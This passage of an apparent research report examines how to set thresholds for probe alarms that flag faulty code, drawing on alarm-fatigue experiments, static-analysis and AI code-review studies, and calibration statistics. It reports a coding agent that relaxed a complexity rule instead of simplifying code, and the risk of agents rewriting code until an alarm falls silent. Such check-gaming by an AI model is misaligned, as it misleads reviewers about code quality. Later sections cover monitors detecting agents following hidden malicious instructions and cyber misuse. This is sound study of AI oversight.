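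Wiczorek and Meyer measured both in their quality-inspection experiment with 80 students at Tel Aviv University. Each picture showed vertical bars whose length was an imperfect sign of whether a product was faulty. Half the products were faulty. The students gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each wrong one, and each point counted as one lottery ticket.

The students first judged 60 products alone, after practice. They then trained with an alarm on 80 products and used it on another 200. One second after each picture appeared, the alarm showed a red bar as advice to sort the product out or a green bar as advice to let it pass. Half the students had a strong alarm (d′ of 2.6, precision of 90%) and half had a weak one (d′ of 1.05, precision of 70%). Within each half, 20 students learned after every decision whether they had been right, and 20 didn't.

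The last column below converts d′ into correct decisions, assuming that people favour neither answer.

| | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| Weak alarm alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Students with the weak alarm, with or without feedback | 1.6 | 79% |
| Strong alarm alone | 2.6 | 90% |
| Students with the strong alarm, no feedback | 2.0 | 84% |
| Students with the strong alarm and feedback | 2.5 | 89% |

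Without feedback, students with the strong alarm did not do significantly better than students working alone, although copying the alarm would have made them right 90% of the time. With feedback, they did almost as well as the alarm. Feedback roughly doubled their reliance, measured by how far their criterion rose after a green bar, and increased their compliance by less. Feedback didn't help students with the weak alarm, who would have done better if they had ignored the alarm.

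Students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study partly followed the weak alarm even though they trusted it less than themselves, and their confidence in their own judgment didn't predict how they used the alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer had expected people to follow an alarm when they trusted it more than themselves. They suggest that people instead treat an alarm as a teammate, combining some of its advice with some of their own judgment regardless of which is better.

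In principle, even the weak alarm could have helped. If its errors were independent of the students' own, someone with a d′ of 1.79 who shifted their criterion by the right amount after each red or green bar would have been right 84% of the time with the weak alarm and 92% with the strong one. The weak alarm did harm because students gave it too much weight, which is hard to avoid without knowing how good the alarm is.

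Researchers have tried to estimate how unreliable an alarm can be before it stops helping. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe cite a review by Wickens and Dixon, among other work, for a minimum reliability of about 75%. Below that level, people may keep using an aid that worsens their performance. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's ability to distinguish signals from noise.

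Accuracy is misleading when faults are rare, but Wickens and Colcombe also give the limit as a d′ of 1.35, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.83. Klassert's probes scored above that on LiveCodeBench and well below it on BigCodeBench-Instruct. An AUC below 0.83 is a reason for concern, but a higher one doesn't show that a probe is good enough, because the true limit depends on how good the reviewers are and how much their errors overlap with the probe's.

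### A threshold that allows for ignored alarms

The cost rule led to a false-alarm rate of 25%, assuming that reviewers act on every alarm. The following calculation assumes probability matching instead. It is an illustration, because nobody has measured how developers respond to probe alarms.

If reviewers act on a share of alarms equal to precision, and choose them at random, the share of all faults that the probe flags and a reviewer acts on is

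hit rate × precision

For the probe with a d′ of 1.81 and a base rate of 5%, this gives:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Precision, and share of alarms acted on | Faults flagged and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87% | 15.5% | 14% |
| 10% | 70% | 27% | 19% |
| 3.5% | 50% | 43% | 21% |
| 1% | 30% | 61% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 84% | 8% |

At the cost-optimal threshold, the probe flags 87% of faults but reviewers act on only 14%. A much stricter threshold flags fewer faults but gets more of them fixed. But tightening the threshold from a false-alarm rate of 3.5% to 1% raises the response rate by a factor of 1.4 and lowers the hit rate by a factor of 1.6, so fewer faults get fixed. Precision can't exceed 100%, so beyond some point a higher response rate can't make up for the faults the alarm no longer flags.

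The best threshold depends on how strongly people react to false alarms. If reviewers were half as sensitive to them, with a response rate midway between precision and 100%, they would act on 58% of alarms at a false-alarm rate of 25% and on 71% at 3.5%. The next table uses the earlier figures of 10 minutes per review and 300 minutes saved per fault caught. The net saving is the response rate multiplied by what the team would save if reviewers acted on every alarm.

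| False-alarm rate | Hours saved per 1,000 changes if reviewers act on every alarm | With the half-strength effect | With full probability matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 171 | 99 | 27 |
| 17% | 167 | 100 | 33 |
| 10% | 154 | 98 | 41 |
| 3.5% | 115 | 82 | 49 |
| 1% | 72 | 58 | 44 |

The best false-alarm rate is about 17% with the half-strength effect, and anything from 10% to 25% is nearly as good. With full matching, the best rate is about 3%. If reviewers check almost every alarm, as the students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment did, the original 25% needs no correction.

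People could also stop responding abruptly. If reviewers acted on every alarm when at least half were right and ignored them all otherwise, the best false-alarm rate would be about 2.2%. The alarm would then catch 21 of 50 faults and save 98 hours. A slightly lower threshold would save nothing, because more than half the alarms would be false and reviewers would ignore them.

Getting people to respond to alarms matters more than finding the exact threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 25%, moving from full matching to the half-strength effect saves 72 hours, whereas the best change of threshold under full matching saves about 23. Making alarms easier to check might therefore save more time than a stricter threshold. A team unsure how its reviewers will respond could reasonably start at a false-alarm rate of around 10%, which saves at least 80% of the maximum in all three columns of the table,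 and record how many alarms the reviewers open.

### What silence does to the rest of the review

A stricter threshold also leaves more faults in the code that the alarm doesn't flag. In the example, lowering the false-alarm rate from 25% to 3.5% raises the share of unflagged changes that are faulty from 0.9% to 2.7%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share is 3.6%. If reviewers take the lack of an alarm as a sign that code is sound, they may read unflagged code less carefully even though the stricter threshold has made it more likely to be faulty.

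The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments usually trusted the alarm when it stayed silent. They checked almost none of the containers without an alarm when 98% of those containers were sound. When 93% were sound, they checked about 40%, but only about 9% if they had an extra task. They knew how reliable the alarm was from practice and from what the researchers told them. Developers, by contrast, may learn of a missed fault only weeks later, so they could keep relying on the alarm's silence after this has stopped being justified.

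People are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people searching cluttered images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Reading code is different from searching an image, but unflagged changes would be most like the 1% condition because few of them would contain faults. For flagged changes, the same effect slightly favours a strict alarm, because a larger share of the changes it flags contain faults, which should make reviewers less likely to miss them.

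An alarm could bring no benefit if it makes reviewers less attentive in ordinary review. Suppose that ordinary review without an alarm finds 30% of faults, or 15 of the 50 in 1,000 changes. With full probability matching and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, reviewers act on alarms for about 11 faults and leave 39 to ordinary review. If ordinary review still finds 30% of those, the total rises to about 22. If less attentive reviewers find only 10%, the total is just under 15, about the same as without the alarm.

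People who notice that an alarm misses things may respond by watching everything themselves. Wickens and Colcombe found signs of this in two experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. They had help from an alert that was wrong on 20 of 80 aircraft in each experiment. It made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second, which used a lower threshold.

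The lower threshold was better on almost every measure. The pilots' d′ for detecting conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first experiment, and their tracking error was about 11% smaller, presumably because they spent less time monitoring the traffic. Responses were about a second slower in some conditions, which fits a mild cry-wolf effect.

This is evidence against strict thresholds, but only from a narrow range of conditions. About half of the aircraft were on course for a conflict, so even the more lenient alert had a precision of about 70%. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to alarms that are usually false. They also consider the size of the improvement partly unexplained. The slower responses may have helped, since a conflict becomes easier to see as the aircraft get closer to each other.

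Researchers disagree about whether false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign in four experiments that they reduce reliance, but cite studies in which false alarms weakened both. If they do, an alarm with a low threshold would make reviewers ignore flagged changes without making them more willing to trust unflagged ones.

### Graded alarms

A probe produces a score, so an alarm could show how likely a fault is instead of only sounding or staying silent. In principle, reviewers could then respond to the strongest alarms immediately and leave the weak ones for later. Wickens and Colcombe report that in a 1988 study by Sorkin and colleagues, such an alarm improved responses when people's other task was difficult.

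Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested the idea on 60 students in the same simulated plant. The students had no way to check the containers. All four alarm systems had a d′ of 1.7, and 30% of the containers were faulty.

| Alarm system | Precision at each level |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, low threshold | 43% |
| Yes or no, high threshold | 69% |
| Two levels of alarm | 29%, 88% |
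| Three levels of alarm | 18%, 50%, 88% |

The simple alarm with the high threshold gave the best results. By the equal-variance formulas, it flagged only about 22 of every 30 faulty containers, while the low-threshold alarm flagged about 29. Yet its users missed fewer faults than the users of any other system, because only they acted on every alarm. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that people can catch more faults with a stricter alarm. It also fits the pilots' results, since the low-threshold alarm here was wrong more often than right and the students had nothing else to look at.

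Students with three levels of alarm did better than those with the low-threshold alarm, mostly because they in effect treated the three levels as a yes-or-no alarm with a higher threshold. Ten of 14 ignored nearly all of the weakest warnings, and half acted on nearly all of the middle ones. Two levels of alarm brought no significant improvement.

The pilots gained even less from the "maybe" alarm level that Wickens and Colcombe added for aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, the hardest cases to judge. It didn't improve detection overall, and in the first experiment it increased tracking error by about 7%. In the second, it made detection worse when tracking was difficult.

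Other ways of presenting the likelihood haven't solved the problem. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, compared raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. The aid helped, but people used it very inefficiently in every format. They did about as well with a plain yes or no as with graded judgments. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid with a d′ of 3 also showed its level of certainty, but people still used it less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's judgments.

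Showing reviewers the probe's score therefore won't reliably make up for a threshold that is too low. It would be safer to interrupt reviewers only when a change scores above one fairly strict threshold, and to list lower-scoring changes, highest score first, for anyone with time to check them.

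## What carries over to developers reviewing code

Programmers have long dealt with warnings that are often wrong, mostly from static analysers and more recently from AI reviewers. These warnings are more like probe alarms than the alarms from bedside monitors or simulated factories are, because the recipient is reading code. But they also describe a problem, whereas a probe alarm gives only a score.

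### Static analysis warnings that developers ignore

Bessey and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, describe how Coverity's customers treated warnings from its static analyser. In their experience, when more than 30% of warnings are false, people ignore the tool and overlook the real faults among the false ones. They also start to label complicated real faults as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20% false warnings in its established checks. The first few warnings mattered most, and about three false ones at the start could put people off the tool.

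These limits are shares of warnings that are false, so they correspond to a precision of 70% and 80%. They come from a company's experience with about 700 customers, not from a measured response rate. They also seem to conflict with Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, in which students checked nearly every alarm even when 90% were false. One likely reason is that the check was quick and showed conclusively whether the alarm was correct. The students also had to keep the alarm, whereas a company can stop using an analyser.

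Many of the warnings that Coverity's customers called false were correct, but the customers didn't understand them. For years the company gave up on checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. The company could find these errors without much difficulty, but they were too hard to explain to many users.

Interviews with developers suggest the same. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 16 professional developers and four graduate students with industry experience. Fourteen of the 20 complained about the tools' output, including false positives and too many warnings. Nineteen said many tools don't explain well enough what the problem is, why it matters or what to do about it. Some thought false positives would be less of a burden if the output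 were clearer. The interviews can't show how many warnings these developers ignored, or which complaint contributed most to people abandoning a tool.

### Effective false positives

Google's Tricorder platform shows static analysis results as comments during code review. In *Tricorder*, Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015) judge its checks by their "effective false positives", the warnings that developers choose not to act on. A correct warning counts as one if the developer doesn't understand it and moves on, while an incorrect warning doesn't count if it leads the developer to make the code more readable.

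*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes a week in 2009 when hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from the analyser FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Google counts unfixed warnings as effective false positives, so the rate was 84%, even though many of those warnings identified real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

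Google's "effective false positive" resembles a clinical alarm that needs no action, since both can be correct and still useless. But Bonafide and colleagues also counted an alarm as actionable if it *should* have led to action, even if a nurse ignored it. Under Google's definition, a warning about a serious fault counts as a false positive if a tired reviewer ignores it. The measure reflects how developers experience alarms, but a team that used it to judge a probe's accuracy would count reviewers' mistakes as the probe's errors.

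Google allows up to 10% effective false positives in code review, which in practice it measures by developers' clicks. Developers can mark a warning "Not useful", ask the code's author to fix it, or apply a suggested fix, and the not-useful rate is the share of these clicks that are "Not useful". In 2015, a check with a 10% not-useful rate went on probation, and the team might switch it off immediately if the rate was above 25%. By 2018, the team disabled checks above 10% until their authors improved them.

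The overall rate of about 5% in late 2014 doesn't mean that developers acted on the other 95% of warnings. Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, which drew only 48 "Not useful" clicks and 716 requests for a fix. Most findings were on unchanged lines and didn't appear in the review by default, and Google couldn't measure how many of the remaining findings developers saw. A warning that a developer reads and ignores without clicking is by definition an effective false positive, but it doesn't affect the click rate.

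A clearer message can reduce effective false positives without a change to the threshold. One Google check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported that the check was wrong. It was right every time, because the developers had used placeholders that the function didn't support. The team rewrote the message to say that the function supported only one kind of placeholder, and the complaints stopped.

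A probe's alarm has no message that could be reworded, so the probe would have to meet such limits through its threshold alone. At a base rate of 5%, the example probe (d′ of 1.81) would catch about 11 of the 50 faults in 1,000 changes with a precision of 70%, about 7 with Coverity's target of 80%, and about 3 with Google's 90%. Developers would probably still fail to find some of the faults behind correct alarms, and those alarms would become effective false positives too.

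### How often developers act on AI review comments

AI reviewers write comments in plain language, often with a suggested fix. The share of comments that developers act on varies widely between field studies. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines tools that run through GitHub Actions, a service for automating tasks in software projects. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) covers Google's AutoCommenter, which flags breaches of the company's written best practices. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) evaluates a review bot at the appliance maker Beko. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) has the largest dataset, with 54,713 comments by three AI agents in 341 open-source Python projects.

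| AI reviewer | What counted as acting on a comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on GitHub Actions | A code change addressed it | 0.9–19.2% |
| AutoCommenter at Google | A later code change resolved it | About 40% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, on Codex pull requests | The author changed the code | 46% |
| Codex, open-source projects | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 54.8% |
| Cursor, open-source projects | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 67.2% |
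| Copilot, open-source projects | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 72.9% |
| Review bot at Beko | Developers accepted and implemented it | 73.8% |

Google's limit of 10% effective false positives, taken literally, would rule out every tool in the table, including Google's own AutoCommenter. Yet the AutoCommenter team concluded that developers were generally satisfied with it. Developers may tolerate more unhelpful comments if they can judge each one quickly.

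The studies use different tools and projects, but *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) notes that recent industrial studies differ mainly in the outcome they treat as evidence of usefulness. Marking a thread as resolved is weak evidence, because a developer can do it without changing the code.

Even a change to the right lines may not fix the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the developer adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. In the paper's artificial revision histories, a rule that counted a comment as resolved once its lines had changed was wrong in nearly three quarters of the cases where the problem remained. That figure shows how badly such a rule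 can fail, but it doesn't measure how often the rule fails in real projects.

Thread status can also make developers look less responsive than they were. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found 114 in which the developer had accepted the suggestion without closing the thread. In another 112, developers said the existing code was deliberate, and in 67 they said the comment was wrong. But only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply, so developers' reasons for not resolving the rest are unknown.

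The kind of comment made a modest difference. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those that didn't. They acted on about 67% of comments about functional problems, which would include fault alarms, and 74% of comments about matters such as naming, documentation and structure. Together, the measured characteristics predicted developers' responses poorly, with an AUC of 0.58.

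Comments without any explanation did best, at 83.7%, but only 16 of those 653 comments concerned functional problems. Most were about things like documentation and spacing, where the suggested change hardly needs explaining. The result is therefore weak support for a probe alarm that gives no explanation.

Sun and colleagues also found that comments on newcomers' code led to changes 16% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the most experienced contributors. Experienced developers may make fewer mistakes or be more willing to reject a comment.

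Developers say they take AI comments seriously. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked how they responded to AI comments, 89% said they checked whether comments were valid, 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and only 4% mostly ignored them. This resembles the careful checking in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, but a developer who checks one comment in five could give the same answer as one who checks them all. Only about 9% of the developers contacted took part.

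AI comments don't necessarily relieve busy reviewers. In the same survey, 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% said slower, but those who used it for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest this is because heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools. At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced the bot, although in one project it fell by about half. These are elapsed times, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading comments.

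### Do reviewers become less careful over time?

Most of the evidence on changes over time concerns how people review AI-written code, rather than how they respond to AI comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents over seven months. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

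Yu and colleagues think that reviewers became habituated and looked less carefully after seeing a lot of acceptable code. They point out that approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, and that reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code from the agents would produce all of these patterns, since good code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals could be rational. They also tried to separate a reviewer's growing experience from the passing of time, and experience seemed to matter more. That comparison is weak, because the two rise together for every reviewer and some people in the analysis had only ten reviews.

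*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for signs of habituation in the wording of about 26,900 review comments from the same dataset and got mixed results. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) reports that developers at ByteDance increasingly accepted comments from an AI reviewer with over 12,000 weekly users. The tool's precision was also improving, so the rise in acceptance fits the laboratory finding that people respond more to alarms that are more often right.

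In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of developers agreed that code review drained them more than it did before AI-assisted coding, and 24% disagreed. Respondents described more and larger pull requests, and authors who couldn't explain their own code. Developers would get probe alarms on top of this workload, but the survey doesn't show that false warnings caused the fatigue.

### Comparing a hospital ward with code review

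The hospital findings are more relevant to code review in some respects than in others.

| Feature | Hospital ward | Code review | Are the hospital findings applicable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Minutes may decide whether a patient survives | There are usually hours or days before release | Less, especially response times in seconds |
| Form | Sounds that staff can't easily avoid | Text that a reviewer may never read | Less, especially findings about noise |
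| Waiting and sorting | Many alarms stop before anyone arrives | Alarms can stay in a list, sorted by score | Less |
| Learning whether an alarm was right | Often at the bedside, within moments | Perhaps weeks later, or never | Less, especially nurses' skill in choosing alarms |
| Who suffers from a miss | The patient | Users, or whoever repairs the code | More, since it is rarely the person who ignored the alarm |
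| Reason given | Usually a measurement, such as low oxygen | A rule from a static analyser, but only a score from a probe | More for static analysis, less for probes |

A code reviewer would also see far fewer alarms than a nurse hears from a single bed. At the cost-optimal threshold in the earlier example, a reviewer who reads ten changes a day would see about three alarms. Exhaustion from constant interruption therefore seems less likely in code review.

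However, some of the differences favour nurses. The nurses in Philadelphia who responded much faster to actionable alarms knew the patients, and they learned something from each visit about which alarms to take seriously. A developer with a list of probe scores has neither advantage. Even when a nurse's phone didn't show the reason for an alarm, the nurse could walk into the room and look at the patient.

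Distance from the harm can also make people indifferent. Bessey and colleagues describe showing customers a serious memory error and asking what would happen if the program hit it. The customers replied that the program would crash and someone would call. Nurses have professional duties to the patient in front of them, so developers may be quicker than nurses to dismiss an alarm when someone else will have to deal with the fault.

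The hospital finding that carries over best is that people respond to how informative an alarm is. Coverity's experience and the laboratory experiments also support it. Estimates of how much each extra alarm slows a nurse down are much less useful for setting a probe's threshold.

### An alarm without a reason

A probe alarm doesn't point to a line or a broken rule, so a false alarm can take longer to deal with than a real one. The developer can stop searching once they find a fault, but if there is none, they have no clear point at which to stop.

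A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a reviewer reading faulty code is equally likely to spot the fault in any given minute and needs ten minutes on average. The longer the search goes on without success, the less likely it is that a fault exists:

odds of a fault after t minutes = initial odds × e^(−t/10)

If the probability of a fault is q, one more minute of review finds it with probability q/10. If catching a fault saves 300 minutes, that minute is worthwhile when q/10 × 300 is more than 1, which means q is above 3.3%. At the cost-optimal threshold in the earlier example, precision is 15.5%, so the odds of a fault start at about 0.18 and reach the stopping point after 17 minutes.

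A false alarm then takes 17 minutes, while a real one takes 8 minutes on average. The reviewer also gives up on about 19% of the real faults. The original calculation allowed ten minutes for every alarm, so checking all 282 took 47 hours. It now takes about 72, and the net saving falls from 171 hours to about 105. These figures are invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them. A team that times only the alarms that led to a fix will underestimate how long the others take.

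Google has already tried and rejected a similar kind of warning. Location-based fault prediction marks parts of the code as likely to contain faults without identifying any particular fault, much like a probe. It was among the tools that largely fell out of use at Google, and Sadowski and colleagues say it doesn't meet their requirement that a problem be obvious and actionable once someone points it out.

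None of the probe or field studies described so far has measured how developers respond to probe alarms. The nearest evidence concerns warnings that give a reason, so it probably overstates how often developers would act on equally precise alarms that show only a score.

### Sending alarms to a coding agent first

A team could send the alarm to a coding agent and involve a person only if the agent finds something. Some developers already hand warnings to agents, as they did in 23 of the 470 discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read. Newman and colleagues recommend that code authors get an AI review before submitting a pull request. Developers in their study rated moving work from reviewers to authors and tools among the most helpful strategies.

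*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes one developer's experiment with this arrangement while building an internal web application. Static analysis warnings went straight to the agent, with instructions to either fix the problem or suppress the warning and give a reason. The developer found the agent's exceptions a good place to start reviewing. But when the developer gave no guidance for a rule about overly complex code, the agent often relaxed the limit instead of simplifying the code.

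The agent did worse when it had only numbers. When the developer gave it counts of the connections between files and asked for a diagnosis, it criticized two parts of the design that the developer had chosen deliberately. A later AI review, which read the code itself and had more detailed instructions, found several real problems and recognized that those two parts had a purpose. This evidence comes from a single application, but it suggests that an agent also needs more than a probe score.

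Agents may also change code that was fine. The developer worried that too many warnings could lead to needlessly elaborate rewrites, and saw signs of this when rules about length made the agent split the user interface into ever smaller pieces. As a rough illustration, suppose that an agent receives the 282 alarms, repairs half of the 44 faulty changes and needlessly edits a fifth of the 238 sound ones. People would have about 70 edits to review instead of 282 alarms. But 22 of the original faults would remain, and if one in ten needless edits introduced a new fault, there would be about 5 more.

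A team could reduce needless edits by requiring the agent to produce a failing test before it changes anything. The developer could then check a specific error instead of searching a whole function. If the agent finds no failing case, the team can leave the code alone and keep the change on a list for optional review. A lower probe score after an edit shouldn't count as proof of a repair, because an agent that rewrites code until the alarm stops may end up with a fault the probe can't detect.

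## Calibrating a threshold and keeping it valid

The earlier examples treated the probe's hit rate and false-alarm rate as known. In practice, a team has to estimate them from a limited number of labelled code changes, and later code may differ from them. A threshold that looks right on the labelled changes can therefore produce far more false alarms than planned, or catch far fewer faults.

Most of the evidence in this section comes from monitors that detect something other than faulty code. The same statistical methods for choosing a threshold apply to code, but the error rates may differ.

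### From labelled changes to a threshold

Suppose a team has settled on a false-alarm budget of 5%. The procedure that Gao used for monitors of AI agents translates to code like this:

1. Declare the alarm unit, for example one code change.
2. Split the labelled changes into training, calibration and test sets, keeping everything from one project or task in the same set.
3. Train the probe on the training set, then freeze it, including the choice of layer and token position.
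4. Score the calibration set and record the highest score in each sound change.
5. Choose the threshold from those scores and freeze it too.
6. Run the probe once on the untouched test set and report the hit rate and false-alarm rate.

Splitting the data by project or task keeps overlap with the training material from inflating the probe's test results. In one of Gao's datasets, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set. Removing them only lowered the hit rate from 72% to 71%, but nobody could have known that beforehand. If the alarm will only serve projects the team already has, newer changes from those projects make a fair test. If it will serve new projects, the team should hold out whole projects.

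The split also determines how many independent examples the team has. Ten functions from one change share a request and a style, so they provide less evidence than ten functions from different changes. One of Gao's test sets contained 2,237 scored moments from web tasks, but only 28 independent sound tasks.

A team that adjusts its threshold after seeing the test results has used the test set as a second calibration set. It then needs new data to measure how the adjusted threshold performs.

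### Changes with many functions

Suppose the probe scores each function separately and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. A sound change stays silent only if none of its functions raises an alarm. If the functions' scores are independent, a sound change with n functions raises an alarm with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If the false alarm rate is 5% per function and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a change with no faulty functions is 23% for five functions, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. To keep this chance at 5% for a ten-function change, the team would have to lower the rate per function to about 0.5%. The example probe (d′ of 1.81) would then catch 22% of faulty functions instead of 57%.

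In practice the scores are unlikely to be independent. The false alarm rate per change would be 5% if all ten functions always raised false alarms together, and 50% if their false alarms never coincided. A team can't tell from the rate per function where in this range its code lies. Recording the highest score in each sound change avoids this problem, because a change raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold.

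In another detection task, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to detect people misusing an AI agent for cyberattacks. Each session was divided into pieces, such as a request or an action. The thresholds flagged 0.8% of the pieces in wholly benign sessions, but 5.4% of those sessions. Sessions in the test set had about 19 scored pieces on average, so if false alarms were independent, roughly 14% of sessions would have been flagged. The false alarms evidently clustered, but the rate per session was still almost seven times the rate per piece.

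Large changes also raise false alarms more often. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per function and independent scores, a correct change with forty functions raises an alarm 18% of the time. The average over all changes could therefore meet the budget while developers who submit large changes often see false alarms. Averaging the functions' scores would reduce this bias, but a single faulty function among forty would then hardly affect the result. Separate thresholds for small and large changes seem better if the team has enough data to calibrate both.

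### How many sound changes are enough

A threshold that 5% of the sound calibration changes exceed can still have a true false-alarm rate above a 5% budget. Tong and colleagues set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 sound cases, and roughly half had a true rate above 5%. This happens because a sample is about as likely to make the rate look too low as too high. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

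A safer threshold has to be higher. Suppose the team uses the highest of its m sound calibration scores. Let t be the unknown score that exactly 5% of all sound changes exceed. The threshold breaks the budget only if it is below t, which requires all m scores to be below t. Each one is below t with probability 0.95, so the chance of breaking the budget is 0.95ᵐ. For a general budget α and an acceptable risk δ of breaking it, the team needs

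(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, or m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With a 5% budget and 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05 and m must be at least 59. At the same confidence, a 10% budget requires at least 29 sound changes and a 1% budget requires at least 299.

Having 59 sound changes doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch anything, since the calculation uses no faulty code. With only 59, the highest score is also the only recorded one the team can use as a threshold, and it is usually much stricter than the budget requires. With more data, the team can use a lower-ranked score and still have 95% confidence. The table assumes one score per change and uses the example probe.

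| Sound calibration changes | Score used as the threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Hit rate at that false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest | 1.7% | 38% |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 2.0% | 40% |
| 372 | 12th highest | 3.2% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% | 52% |

A threshold known to give a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% would have a hit rate of 57%. The team with 59 sound changes loses about a third of those hits because it doesn't know its false-alarm rate precisely.

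A weaker guarantee needs less data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare this high-confidence approach with one that keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over possible calibration sets. For a 5% budget, the weaker guarantee needs only 19 sound units. With 100 units, it allows four false alarms in the calibration set, while the high-confidence approach allows one. But a team has only one calibration set, and with 100 units the weaker guarantee leaves about a 44% chance that the team's false-alarm rate exceeds 5%. That risk could be acceptable if a false alarm takes up ten minutes of a developer's time, especially if the team tracks the rate afterwards.

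In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, applying a single threshold to a verifier's scores for all steps of a mathematical solution was competitive with methods that modelled each step separately. It detected errors earlier, though not always as many. This is some reason to start with a simple rule.

Wrong labels are unusually harmful here because the threshold depends on the few highest scores. Suppose 3% of the changes labelled "sound" contain a fault that the tests missed. A calibration set of 59 would then have an 83% chance of including at least one faulty change. If the probe gives that change a high score, the team will set its threshold too high. When Alfano and colleagues read the flagged pieces that were labelled benign but came from harmful sessions, many appeared to be harmful. A team should therefore check its highest-scoring "sound" changes by hand before setting the threshold.

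### An audit of four monitors

Gao applied the procedure to four prediction tasks. The monitors predicted whether a request was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in its data, and whether an agent would fail a task on a website. None of the tasks involved faults in code. The table shows the monitors that combined hidden states with the visible text.

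| Target | Sound calibration units | AUC | False alarms at the 5% setting | Hits at the 5% setting | False alarms at the 10% setting | Hits at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Following hidden instructions | 100 | 0.80 | 0% | 3% | 20% | 58% |
| Failed web task | 23 | 0.87 | – | – | – | – |

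Gao had required a hit rate of at least 80% at both settings, and no monitor reached it. Gao chose that standard for the project, and a team could reasonably accept a lower hit rate. The reasons the monitors fell short are more useful than the fact that they did, because each reason needs a different remedy.

Gao set no threshold for failed web tasks because there was too little data. Certifying a threshold for even a 10% false-alarm budget requires 29 sound units, and only 23 were available. An alarm that never fires would have had a false-alarm rate of 0%, which a careless report could have presented as a success.

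Too little data probably also explains part of the result for high-stakes requests. With 69 sound units, only the highest score qualified as a threshold for the 5% setting, and the monitor's false-alarm rate was 0.7%. For this AUC, the equal-variance formulas predict a hit rate of about 78% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

More data can't help when too many faulty units score below the highest-scoring sound ones. For refusals, a less cautious threshold for the 5% budget would have raised the hit rate of the monitor that used only hidden states from 72% to just 75%. The problem was much worse for detecting hidden instructions, the task on which the monitor mentioned earlier caught none of 38 cases despite its AUC of 0.92. That monitor averaged the hidden states over the whole request, and even at the 10% setting it caught only four cases.

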